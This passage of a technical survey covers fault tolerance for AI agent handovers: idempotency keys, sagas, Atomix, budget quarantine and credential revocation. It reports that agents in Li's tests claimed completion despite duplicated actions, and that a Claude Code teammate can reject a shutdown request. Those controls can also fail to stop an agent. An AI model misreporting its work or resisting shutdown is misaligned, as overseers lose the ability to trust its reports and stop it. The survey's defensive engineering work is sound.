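B can look at the supplier's list of recent orders before it decides. If A's order is there, B can skip it. But an empty list could mean either that the order was lost or that it is still on its way. Li proves that no rule based only on such checks is safe if a request can be delayed without limit:

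1. Suppose A's order was lost. To finish the job, B has to send a new one at some point. Say its rule always leads it to do so within an hour.
2. Now suppose that A's order will arrive after two hours. Until then B sees the same empty list, so it follows the same rule and sends a new order within the hour.
3. A's order arrives, and the supplier ships 40 laptops.

A rule with a longer wait fails in the same way if the delay is longer than the wait, so B needs a known limit on the delay. If the supplier never processes a request more than 10 minutes after the customer sent it, and its list is at most 2 minutes out of date, B can wait 12 minutes and then trust the list. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

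Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services that included billing, email and deployment, and compared what the agents did with a complete ledger of the effects. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models duplicated one in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, and when the network had delivered it twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate. A better model therefore helps mainly when it can check what happened.

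In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a supervisor who relied on these reports would have missed most of the duplicates. Li inserted the faults deliberately, so the rates don't show how often they occur in practice. The agents were also recovering from their own failed calls, whereas a replacement starts with less information because it has only what the old agent's harness wrote down.

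### Idempotency keys

The supplier can remove the uncertainty if it accepts an idempotency key, a fixed identifier that lets it recognise a repeated request. The handover then works like this:

1. Before A sends anything, its harness creates the key `laptops-58` and stores it in the shared record with the exact order.
2. A's harness sends the order with the key. The network delays it, and A goes silent.
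3. B's harness reads the record and sends the stored order with the same key. The supplier hasn't seen the key before, so it places order 9001 and saves that result under `laptops-58`.
4. A's order arrives. The supplier finds the key, places no new order and returns the number 9001.

If A's order had arrived first, B would have received the same number. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until a reply arrives leads to exactly one execution in all five cases. The supplier must act on each key at most once, return the original result for a repeat, and continue a half-finished batch where it stopped. In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) adds that the receiver must claim the key in a single indivisible step before it acts. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the receiver could treat the key as unused for both.

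The protection depends on B using A's key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from four things:

key = hash(agent's identity, type of action, content of the request, time period)

A hash is a short code that changes if any part of its input changes. This formula works for an agent that soon retries its own call, but B has a different identity and may be acting in a later time period. Even if the formula left out identity and time period, the key would probably change, because B's model would write the order from scratch. If A wrote "20 laptops, deliver to the Berlin office" and B writes "Twenty laptops for the new office in Berlin", the supplier receives two different keys and processes two orders.

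*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from chosen fields of the request. If those are the product number, quantity and address, B can word the delivery note differently and still get the same key. But if the company needs another 20 laptops that afternoon, that order also gets the same key, and the system returns the first order's result without ordering anything. By default the system recognises a repeat for only 24 hours, so if B takes over after a weekend, its repeat counts as a new order.

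Jarmak's rule avoids both errors. The key identifies the intended action, every retry reuses it, and new work gets a new key. At a handover, this means the harness has to store the key before the first attempt, and B has to resend the stored order instead of composing its own. The exact wording can matter even when B has the right key. The billing service in Li's test, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details of the charge have changed, so B gets an error instead of making a second charge.

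When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used keys in 98% of runs. Each remaining duplicate involved an agent that had left out the key on its first attempt or changed it on a retry. When software attached the keys for the agents, 99% of runs produced exactly the required effects. This is good evidence that the harness should be responsible for keys, not the model.

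Some services accept no keys and offer no reliable way to check whether a request went through. Jarmak recommends that the system then record the outcome as unknown and stop until a person has found out what happened. For an order of laptops, this can be done with a short phone call.

### Sagas and the limits of undoing

A handover often happens when a job is between steps. Suppose A also had to book an installer and then email the staff. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a method for long database jobs, which delayed shorter ones by holding on to resources. A saga splits a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, and other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions succeed or it runs compensating transactions to amend what the job had already done.

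If A vanished after booking the installer, B could finish the saga by emailing the staff, or undo it by cancelling the installer and then the laptops. Either way, B needs a record of which steps are complete. Undoing can also fail when B doesn't know whether a step went through. If B cancels an order that hasn't arrived yet, the supplier finds nothing to cancel, then accepts the order when it arrives a minute later. B could instead cancel by the order's key, if the supplier remembers cancelled keys and refuses any order that arrives with one.

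Other people can see and act on each completed step while the saga is still running. Compensation can therefore leave harm behind:

- After a double payment, a refund returns the money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Li counts such cases as duplicates because "a refunded double charge was still charged".
- After a wrong email, B can send a correction. Some of the staff may already have cancelled their plans for the day.
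- If A sent a salary list to the wrong company, the company can delete the file, but its employees may have read or copied it.

For actions like these, it is safer to hold them back until the system knows that the rest of the job will stand.

### How Atomix decides when an action may become final

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this for AI agents. It sits between the agents and their tools and groups tool calls that belong together into a transaction. A small piece of software for each tool, called an adapter, declares which resources a call touches and whether the system can undo its effect. Atomix treats effects in three main ways:

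| Type of effect | Example | While the agent works | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | Happens at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Can be held back | A change to a local file | Waits | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a money transfer | Waits, and the agent receives a notice that it is queued | Atomix carries it out | Atomix discards it |

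To determine when a transaction can safely commit, Atomix gives work an epoch. Here an epoch is a position in the order of all the work, rather than a count of changes of holder as it is elsewhere. Each resource has a frontier, a marker that advances through these epochs. The orchestrator, the part of the harness that coordinates the agents, may move a resource's frontier to epoch e only after every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has committed or aborted.

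When an agent's calls have all returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals its transaction, after which nobody can add anything to it. If e(T) is the highest epoch in a sealed transaction T, then T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

Atomix also checks that nothing T read has changed since, and aborts T for a retry if something has.

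### A handover under these rules

Suppose agents A and B handle deliveries for an online shop. A has to reserve a delivery slot for a customer's order and email the customer the date. A goes silent halfway through, and B takes over. In this simplified run, each agent has one transaction with one epoch.

| Step | A (epoch 7) | B (epoch 8) | Frontier for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves a slot on Tuesday, which takes effect at once, then goes silent | | 7 |
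| 2 | | Reserves a slot on Wednesday and requests the email. Atomix holds the email, and B's sealed transaction waits | 7 |
| 3 | The orchestrator gives up on A, then seals and aborts its transaction. Atomix cancels the Tuesday slot | | 8 |
| 4 | | Atomix makes the Wednesday slot final and sends B's email | 8 |
| 5 | Resumes and requests an email about Tuesday. Atomix refuses, because A's transaction is closed | | 8 |

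The customer receives one email, with the right date. With ordinary tool calls, A's late email would have followed B's.

At step 3 the orchestrator still acts on a timeout. If it never gave up on A, B would wait forever. Wrongly suspecting A does less harm here than with an ordinary lock, because A can't get anything more through Atomix once its transaction is closed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested both ways of getting the frontier wrong, with 200 trials each. A frontier that never moved blocked every transaction, and one that moved before earlier work had finished let all 200 commit in the wrong order.

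Atomix can miss a request that is still on its way to an outside service. Suppose a network delay keeps A's reservation from reaching the courier until after step 3. Atomix records a reversible effect only after the tool returns its result, so at step 3 it has no record of a Tuesday slot to cancel, and the courier ends up holding two slots. Atomix's guarantee excludes actions that a service carries out before the adapter has recorded them. Idempotency keys could help if B repeated A's exact request, but most of the example keys in *Atomix* include the epoch, so they would change at the handover.

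### What the fault tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with older methods that they reimplemented for the same test system. In one test, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or unfinished effects. In another test, the system tried 500 times to send an email from a transaction that then aborted, so no email should have gone out.

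| Method | Clean successes | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Saving the workflow's state and replaying it | 53% | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 7% | 400 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

Every method delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't reach zero unwanted emails by blocking everything. The saga's 400 unwanted emails show that compensation works poorly for messages. Two other methods matched Atomix in stopping every unwanted email but needed more code for each tool. With only 30 tasks, the difference of one success in the table is too small to show that Atomix recovers better than replay. A larger comparison with a 10% fault rate also found no statistically clear difference between the two.

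With no faults, the same model completed 60% of ten tasks under Atomix. Its 57% under heavy faults may therefore be close to the model's own limit on these tasks, though ten tasks is a small sample.

Mohammadi and colleagues also killed the process 50 times at each of four points around an action, and no action ran twice. When they killed it before the action ran, the action was lost every time, so something still had to detect the loss and restart the action. These were unit tests of a single-process prototype, and they don't claim the same protection for systems spread over several machines.

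Atomix also depends on correct declarations from developers. When the designers deliberately declared the wrong type for the emails, 300 of the 500 went out. Declaring too few resources let conflicting changes through in 66 of 200 trials. Atomix has no control over an agent that reaches a service without going through an adapter.

### One piece of work, several attempts

The laptop example went wrong when B's order counted as new work. Jarmak's monograph, published in August 2026, separates a piece of work from the attempts to carry it out. "Order 20 laptops for Berlin" is the work, and it has one permanent identifier. A and B each make a separate attempt at it. When A dies, its attempt ends, but the work stays open until it has a recorded outcome.

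Each outside action also has its own identifier, which can serve as the idempotency key. The identifier belongs to the work, so B inherits it. The work also has an epoch, again in the usual sense, which stays the same if A's harness restarts A and increases if the work passes to B.

Jarmak sets out eleven rules, which she calls contracts. Several apply directly to a handover:

- Accepted work can't disappear silently.
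- Only the current epoch may commit a change at a protected resource, even if the old worker is still running.
- A late "finished" message from an old attempt can't change the state of the work.
- An outside action must be safe to repeat, or the record must say that its outcome is uncertain.

Her example of the epoch rule is a work item called W-311, which passes from worker A to worker B without anyone telling A. The target rejects A's late change because its epoch is old, as with a fencing token. B's change has the current epoch, so it proceeds to the normal checks, but the target may still refuse it if, for example, the code fails its tests.

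The epoch stops A from acting after the handover, and the key stops B from repeating what A did before it. As with the customer's balance earlier, B can also make an ordinary check reliable by registering its epoch with the supplier before it reads the list of orders. If the list is empty, B can safely send its own order, because the supplier will refuse A's if it arrives later. Li's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the late request still goes through. But an outside supplier is more likely to accept a key than a customer's epoch.

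### Where to kill the worker

Jarmak argues that a team should establish by experiment that its system recovers, and not infer it from a diagram of the design. Her tests start with a precise claim, for example that after a sudden kill during the creation of a support ticket, the system resumes the job and does not create a second ticket. The team then kills the worker at five points for every outside action. Applied to the laptop order, they are:

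| When the test kills A | What is true at that moment | What a correct recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the order | The supplier has nothing | Starts the step |
| After sending, before the supplier acts | The order is on its way | Ends with one order, or reports the outcome as unknown |
| After the supplier acts, before A receives the reply | The order exists, and A has no confirmation | Ends with one order, or reports the outcome as unknown |
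| After the reply, before the harness saves it | The order exists, but the record doesn't show it | Ends with one order, or reports the outcome as unknown |
| After the harness has saved the result | The record is correct | Recognises the finished step and doesn't repeat it |

In the middle three rows, B finds the same entry, "sending order". A system can pass at one of these points and fail at the next, so the test has to stop A at a named step rather than "about two seconds in", which could fall at any step.

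The test software must confirm that the kill happened where intended, and it must not give the replacement any information that the real system would lack. Jarmak also recommends running a deliberately naive version that restarts the job from the beginning. If this version doesn't create duplicates whenever the kill comes after the supplier has acted, something is wrong with the test. The team should also repeat the kills during one long run, because queues and leftover leases can make a third failure worse than the first.

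### Faults in which nothing crashes

Two parts of a system can also disagree about what has happened while both keep running. Jarmak's monograph lists five representative faults of this kind and what a correct system must show:

| Fault | What a correct system must show |
|---|---|
| The reply is lost after the outside service has acted | It treats the call as uncertain, checks with the service before resending, and records what it found |
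| A delayed reply arrives after a retry has begun | The two lead to one effect, or the record says that the outcome is unknown |
| A worker loses its lease but keeps running | The target rejects its writes because of their epoch, and the log shows the rejection |
| The old worker reports that it has finished after the new one has succeeded | The system rejects the report and keeps the new worker's result |
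| The code changes between its final check and its publication | The system refuses to publish and checks again |

The log entries matter because the final state can be correct by chance. If A's late write never arrived during the test, the final state would be the same as if the target had rejected it.

Jarmak describes this list as a protocol she has not run. The same caution applies to most of her recommendations, which draw on tests of databases, storage systems and cluster software. Her own measurements are two small demonstrations. In one, she killed a worker after it requested a code merge but before it recorded the result. A naive system requested the merge again and reported success, while a guarded one made only one request, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. In the other, a system recovered from one kill and passed all 13 of its checks. She says this covers one kill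 point in one configuration, and that she never ran her planned comparison of different systems.

Li's experiments and the Atomix crash tests provide more data, but neither tests a handover between AI agents, because Li's agents recover from their own failed calls and the Atomix tests cover a single process. A handover test should also run A and B on different models, so that it can show whether B uses the stored key and the exact order when it would naturally write its own.

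## Reassigning a spending limit while a payment may still complete

When a worker agent goes silent with part of a shared budget unspent, a coordinator can take that part back and give it to another worker. But if the silent worker had already sent a payment, the team may spend the same money twice. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can happen with a grant that allows two paid actions:

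1. The coordinator gives worker A one unit, the right to one action, and gives worker B the other.
2. B makes a payment with its unit.
3. A sends a payment, but the reply never arrives.
4. The coordinator's timeout ends. It treats A as dead and refunds A's unit.
5. B receives the refunded unit and makes another payment.
6. A's payment completes.

The workers have now made three payments on a grant that allowed only two. The usual check on a shared budget is that the workers' shares never add up to more than the total, and this check passes at every step.

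An idempotency key wouldn't have helped, because B's second payment is a separate payment with its own key. Switching off A's machine before the refund wouldn't have helped either, because the payment had already left it.

### Keeping an uncertain payment on the books

Zhu and Wang propose reserving a unit before the payment goes out and keeping it charged until the payment service proves either that the payment succeeded or that it had no effect and never will, or until an administrator permanently writes the unit off. A timeout may prompt the coordinator to ask the service what happened, but it never frees the unit.

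Every unit is always in exactly one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | A worker or the coordinator may spend it |
| In transit | One holder has given it up and the next has not yet accepted it |
| Reserved | A worker has set it aside for a payment that can't have gone out yet |
| Quarantined | The payment may have gone out, and its outcome is unknown |
| Committed | A receipt shows that the payment went through |
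| Forfeited | An administrator has written it off, and nobody can use it again |

The totals must satisfy this identity after every step, including a step interrupted by a crash:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

With these rules, the example goes as follows. Every row adds up to two.

| What happens | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
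|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator receives the grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It sends A and B one unit each | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B accept their units | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B reserves its unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B clears its payment for sending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B's receipt arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
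| A clears its payment for sending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A's reply never arrives and the timeout ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B asks to make another payment and is out of units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A's receipt finally arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the service instead proved that A's payment had no effect, A's unit would become available again and the coordinator could have it moved to B. If nobody ever found out whether the payment took effect, an administrator could mark the unit as forfeited, and the team would have made either one or two payments.

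The ledger moves a unit from reserved to quarantined just before A sends the payment. If A crashes while its unit is still reserved, the payment can't have gone out, so the system can release the unit without querying the service. If A crashes just after the move, the unit may stay quarantined even though A sent nothing. The opposite order would be more dangerous, because A could send a payment and crash before the ledger quarantined the unit.

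The coordinator could make the same refund mistake while handing out units. If it sends a unit to A, hears nothing and takes the unit back, A may already have accepted it, and both could then spend it. Each transfer therefore has a single record that can change only once, from pending to either accepted or cancelled. The unit stays in transit until the record changes.

The ledger can also track amounts. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a worker reserves $10 and three calls to a paid service. The receipt shows that the worker used $7.30 and one call, so the other $2.70 and two calls become available. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing, and the system rejects a different receipt for the same payment.

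The IETF draft protocol *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026) has a similar rule for agent spending. If an operation's outcome is unknown and it may have had an outside effect, the protocol charges for it. Delegation transfers authority instead of copying it.

### What an epoch cannot show

The coordinator might try to make the refund safe with an epoch. Suppose A's unit has epoch 7, and all payments pass through a gateway that can refuse them. When A goes silent, the coordinator raises the epoch to 8 at the gateway, which then rejects any new request with epoch 7.

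This works like any fencing token and stops every request from A that arrives after the epoch changes. But the gateway may have accepted A's payment just before the change, and that payment can still complete. A is silent and the epoch is 8 whether or not this happened, so the coordinator can't tell from those facts whether A's unit is safe to refund.

To show that the payment had no effect, the gateway must confirm that the new epoch is in force and that it never accepted the payment. The new epoch must be in force before the gateway checks for the payment, just as B had to register its epoch before reading the supplier's list in the laptop example. After that, a payment the gateway hasn't already accepted can never go through, so the refund is safe.

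Zhu and Wang prove that under this rule one unit of the spending limit can never cover both a late payment by the old holder and a new payment by its successor. They add that the proof fails if a timeout, an expired lease or a failure detector replaces the gateway's evidence. It also fails if only the coordinator's own database checks the epoch, because A may be able to log in to the payment service directly.

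The rule can hold up more of the budget than the uncertain payment. Suppose A had five units and went silent with a one-unit payment unresolved and the other four units unspent. Once the coordinator has raised the epoch, it can't reissue the four to a replacement until every payment A made under the old epoch is settled or written off. It may therefore be worth writing off one unit to free the other four. The coordinator also needs A's ledger to prove that those four are unspent, so it helps to keep the ledger somewhere that survives the loss of A's machine.

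### Dividing the budget before the network breaks

Sometimes the coordinator keeps part of the budget undivided, so that whichever worker needs it can have it. This works while the workers can reach the coordinator. Zhu and Wang show that it can't work for workers on opposite sides of a partition. Suppose one unit is left and each worker must be able to spend it without contacting anyone:

1. If only A receives a request to spend, A has to approve it.
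2. If only B receives a request, B has to approve it.
3. If both receive one, A has the same information as in the first case and B has the same information as in the second. Both approve, and the team makes two payments with one unit.

Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because if each worker sometimes approves, both might. This is the CAP trade-off applied to a single unit of budget, where either somebody has to wait or the team may overspend.

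The solution is to decide, before contact is lost, who may spend each unit. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) credits this technique, called escrow, to O'Neil (1986). Escrow splits a resource among the copies of a database so that each copy can use its share without contacting the others.

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, used escrow to build a bounded counter, a shared number that can't cross a set limit. In their example, the counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract one. Site 1 starts with all 30 and gives 10 each to sites 2 and 3. Later the sites have the following rights:

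| Site | Rights received or created | Rights given away | Rights used | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Site 2 has 11 because it added one to the counter, which created a new right. The counter now stands at 40 + 1 − 11 = 30. That is 20 above the limit, which matches the 20 rights left.

The sites don't need up-to-date information about each other. Only site 1 can use or give away its own rights, so it always has a complete record of what it has used and given away. It may not yet have learned of a transfer from another site, so its count can be too low but never too high. A site without enough rights must refuse the request or get more from another site. Additions can't break a lower limit, so any site can accept them at any time. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system, which can add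 payments to its budget without coordination but needs enough in the local share before it buys supplies.

A bounded counter keeps a number in a database within a limit, and using a right changes that number directly. When an agent makes a payment, the worker uses the right in one system and the money moves in another, so a lost reply can leave the two systems inconsistent. Zhu and Wang combine escrow with quarantine to address this problem.

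### The cost in idle budget

Suppose a company divides $500 equally among ten agents. An agent that needs $80 has to stop at $50, even if the other nine have spent nothing. The coordinator can move money between agents while the network works, but not during a partition, so an agent that has used up its share then must wait.

The system also has to reserve the most a payment could cost, because the actual price is available only afterwards. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared reserved amounts with actual costs for calls to language models, which are priced by the amount of text. His simplest estimate was four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a $2 call ties up $10 until its receipt arrives, so an agent with $50 can have five calls open at once instead of 25. If the receipt never arrives, the full $10 stays charged. An estimate that was adjusted using past calls was about twice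 the actual cost. Counting the text with the provider's own tool gave an estimate close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

To limit the waste, Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget by expected need, keeping small reserves in several places, and moving money before a planned disconnection. For large payments, they suggest choosing services that can report later whether a payment went through. None of this helps with a payment whose outcome nobody can establish, and that part of the budget may stay unusable forever.

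An agent could also tie up part of the spending limit, on purpose or through a fault, by starting many payments and leaving them unresolved. It can tie up only its own share, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much any one agent can reserve.

Whether to keep units charged when the outcome is uncertain depends on what the budget limits. Doing so makes sense for payments to suppliers or changes to a live system. For a limit on cheap calls to a search service, it may be better to refund the units on timeout and accept an occasional small overrun.

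### What Zhu and Wang tested

The tests cover small models and one prototype, with no language model and no real payment service.

Zhu and Wang wrote two models in TLA+, the language that Amazon used after its DynamoDB outage. One covers payments, refunds and changes of epoch for two units and two workers. A program checked all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation. The other covers splitting and rejoining budgets, and its 21 states also contained no violation. A separate JavaScript program checked the payment model and reached the same number of states. Because it follows the same design, it could confirm that the rules work together but might miss an error in the design.

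They also broke the rules deliberately. When they allowed a refund on timeout, both programs found the error within a few steps. The JavaScript version reached an unsafe refund after three steps and a payment with no unit to cover it after five. When they let the splitting model rejoin budgets using old, overlapping certificates, four units became eight.

The prototype ran a worker's ledger and a payment gateway as two processes, each with its own SQLite database. The tests covered ten scenarios and killed a process nine times at chosen moments, such as just before and just after the ledger saved a receipt. In one scenario, the gateway accepted a payment before the epoch changed and completed it afterwards. A separate checker examined 313 records and found no violation in these ten scenarios. It did detect the overspending in an extra run that refunded on timeout.

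The crash tests covered moving what was left of a budget to a new epoch in the same ledger. They didn't cover moving a unit from one worker's ledger to another's, because the prototype didn't transfer budget between ledgers.

Zhu and Wang both work at Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents. They have not released their test software, so other researchers can't yet repeat the runs. But the case against refunding on timeout doesn't depend on those tests, because anyone can check the six steps of the example by hand.

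### When the ledger balances and the money does not

The six totals can add up perfectly while the team overspends. The limit holds for real payments only if the ledger and the gateway together meet four conditions. Zhu and Wang show that each is necessary by describing what happens without it:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Only one worker owns each unit | Two workers reserve the same unit under different keys, and both pay |
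| Each reservation leads to at most one payment | The service pays twice, and the ledger records one payment |
| The receipt shows the full charge | The service charges one unit and reports zero, so the ledger frees the unit |
| The gateway blocks old requests before anyone reuses the unit | An old request goes through after the unit has a new holder |

The organisation therefore has to trust the gateway and the party that signs the receipts. Every payment must also go through the gateway, because if an agent can enter the company's card number on a website, that payment doesn't appear in the ledger. The ledgers must survive crashes without losing or changing saved records.

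The gateway must also be able to enforce the maximum charge. Khan found that the usual limit on answer length doesn't cap the hidden reasoning some language models do before they answer, even though providers bill for it. Taxes, exchange rates and later corrections can also push a bill above the reserved amount unless the budget rules include them.

Many outside services won't meet these conditions. If a service issues receipts but can't recognise a repeated request, the system can still withhold units that may have been spent, but some of them may never become available again. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger shows only what the agent claims to have spent. If two separate grants cover the same money, total spending can also exceed the real limit while each ledger stays within its own limit.

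### CapLease and Token Budgets

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related error. A user approves one transfer of $500, and the system gives the agent a single-use token. The transfer succeeds but the reply never arrives, so the agent asks to make the transfer again. If the system records only which tokens have been used, it issues a new one, and the agent sends another $500.

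Their system, CapLease, ties the permission to the user's approval instead of to a token. Each permitted use is a slot that goes from Issued to Prepared to Committed. The slot becomes Prepared before the payment goes out, and a retry must use the same slot and idempotency key. The system can revoke a slot only while it is Issued. With a grant of two uses, CapLease should therefore also refuse the third payment in Zhu and Wang's example, because A's slot would stay Prepared after the timeout.

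Xu and colleagues tested how often agents ask again, in 10,152 runs with three families of models. Every run included an uncertain outcome:

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it requested an equivalent action again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation never arrived | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |
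| All runs | 39.8% |

The system that recorded only which tokens had been used issued a new token every time, while CapLease never did. Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules. CapLease never allowed more uses than the user had approved. Some actions ran twice, but only when the receiving service did not recognise repeated keys.

CapLease has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it treated as new from 13.9% to 0.9%.

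An ordinary server-side ledger that kept the same records gave equal protection in these tests, so the benefit comes from the lasting record, not the form of the permission. Both designs require every worker to reach one authoritative record before acting, but Zhu and Wang's workers can keep spending their own shares when they can't reach the coordinator, as long as they can reach the payment gateway.

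Khan's *Token Budgets* deals with mistakes inside a single program. He collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent. Because he selected only failures, the cases don't show how common overspending is. In one recurring error, several sub-agents checked the same remaining budget at once and each spent it.

Khan's remedy is a budget type for the programming language Rust. The compiler rejects code that copies or reuses a budget after handing it to a sub-agent. In his test of the recurring error, an unprotected Python program overspent in all 30 runs and the Rust version in none. A Python counter with a proper lock also never overspent, so the advantage of the Rust type is that a programmer can't forget the protection.

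Within the program, the compiler can stop a coordinator from giving the same unit to two workers, but it can't determine whether an external payment service has acted on a request from a worker that no longer answers.

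## Stopping an AI agent and withdrawing its credentials

Handing over a lock or a budget would be simpler if the others could be sure the silent agent can no longer act. For a server in a cluster, a power switch or the shared disk can confirm this. An AI agent is harder to isolate, because much of what it starts runs on machines its owner doesn't control.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels an agent's task, receives a successful reply, revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's process has ended. But the agent had already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Although the controller's three observations were all correct, a worker on another machine can still read the message and turn the reservation into, say, a purchase.

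### The routes to a resource

Suppose again that A was changing the customer table when it went silent, and B is waiting to take over. A is isolated only when nothing it started can still change the table.

| Route | What closes it | What shows that it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| A's harness process | Ending the process from outside, and disabling whatever would restart it | The operating system no longer lists it, or the machine is off |
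| Child processes and sub-agents | Ending everything in A's container, and cancelling each sub-agent that runs elsewhere | The container is gone, and each remote service reports a final state for its sub-agent and anything that sub-agent started |
| Scheduled jobs | Deleting A's timers and triggers, and ending runs that have begun | The scheduler lists no job from A, and every run has a recorded result |
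| Queued requests | Blocking new requests from A, and cancelling or finishing those already accepted | Every accepted request has a recorded result, with no gaps in the numbering |
| Credentials | Revoking A's credentials and any that A created from them | The issuer reports all of them as inactive, and no service still relies on an earlier check |
| Instructions to other agents | Withdrawing the tasks that A gave them | Each agent's harness reports that the task has ended, or that somebody else has authorised it |

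A's own statement that it has stopped isn't enough for any of these routes. Jarmak's similar rule for finished work lets a worker's report mark its attempt as ready for checking, but the work counts as complete only with independent evidence.

Instructions to other agents are easy to overlook. Suppose A asked agent C at 13:55 to delete duplicate customers. C has its own machine and credentials, so ending A's process and revoking A's token don't affect C. Stopping C altogether may go too far, because another team may have asked for the same clean-up. Zhu and Wang propose recording which grant of authority each task relies on. When the organisation retires A's grant, C may continue only if another valid grant covers the task on its own. The system has to switch the task to that grant explicitly and keep a receipt.

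Checking the routes one by one can also miss a message that is moving between them. A scheduler may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a job, and the receiving service may report an empty incoming queue just before the job arrives. Both reports are true, but the job is still on its way. To rule this out, the coordinator has to match every message sent with an outcome at the other end, which requires each message to have its own number.

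### Asking an agent to stop

Most toolkits for building agents let a program cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six toolkits. In all five Python toolkits, a tool running on a separate thread could still make its change after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the sixth, written in JavaScript, this happened even without a separate thread. Three of the Python toolkits did prevent the change when Python could interrupt the tool's code, so whether a cancellation works may depend on how the tool is written.

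Time limits had similar problems. In three toolkits the change arrived after the timeout, and CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by refusing to put its own time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and made no change, but the same task without heartbeats made the change after it was cancelled. The tests used small programs without a language model, so they show what can happen but not how often.

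A further difficulty in Claude Code's agent teams is that an agent can refuse to shut down. If A is a teammate and the user tells the lead to shut it down, the lead sends A a shutdown request. According to Anthropic, A can approve the request and exit, or reject it with an explanation. Even if A approves, it finishes its current request or tool call before exiting. In Claude Code's auto mode, software reviews messages between agents before delivery, and if it blocks the shutdown request, A never receives it.

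Several signs that A has stopped are weaker than they look:

| What the user sees | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Claude Code reports the shutdown request as sent | The request is in A's mailbox file |
| A's row disappears from the list of agents | Every agent in the list has been idle for 30 seconds. A is still running and can still receive messages |
| A has stopped running inside the lead's terminal | A later message from Claude can bring it back |
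| The lead's session has ended | A teammate's separate terminal session may still exist |

Messaging a stopped agent can therefore restart it by accident. Suppose B has taken over the customer table, and the lead asks A where it saved the migration script. If A had been running inside the lead's terminal, Claude Code brings it back, restores any saved conversation and gives it the question as its next prompt. A may then return to its old plan while B is changing the table.

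Teammates can also run in separate panes through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. If a tmux session is still running after the lead's session ends, the user has to find it and end it by hand.

If the lead goes silent, no teammate can replace it. The session that starts a team leads it until that session ends, and the user can't transfer leadership. The user can start a new session with a new team, but should first check that nothing from the old team is still running.

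Even if A agrees to a request to stop, that doesn't confirm that it is isolated. The user can stop a teammate directly in the lead's terminal, without its agreement. Ending the lead's session also ends the teammates inside it, and resuming that session doesn't restore them. But a script that A started may keep running, and an outside service may still carry out a request it has accepted.

### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

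Withdrawing A's credentials doesn't need A's cooperation, but it may not take effect immediately. A self-contained token includes its own permissions and expiry time, with the issuer's signature. A service that verifies the signature without contacting the issuer will keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires.

If the service accepts A's token until it expires, and A makes 5 calls a second, A can make 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 more calls when the token has an hour left, or 300 when it has a minute left. If the service checks with the issuer at every call, only requests it accepted before the issuer revoked the token can still go through.

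Suppose that contacting the issuer takes 20 milliseconds. The costs are then as follows:

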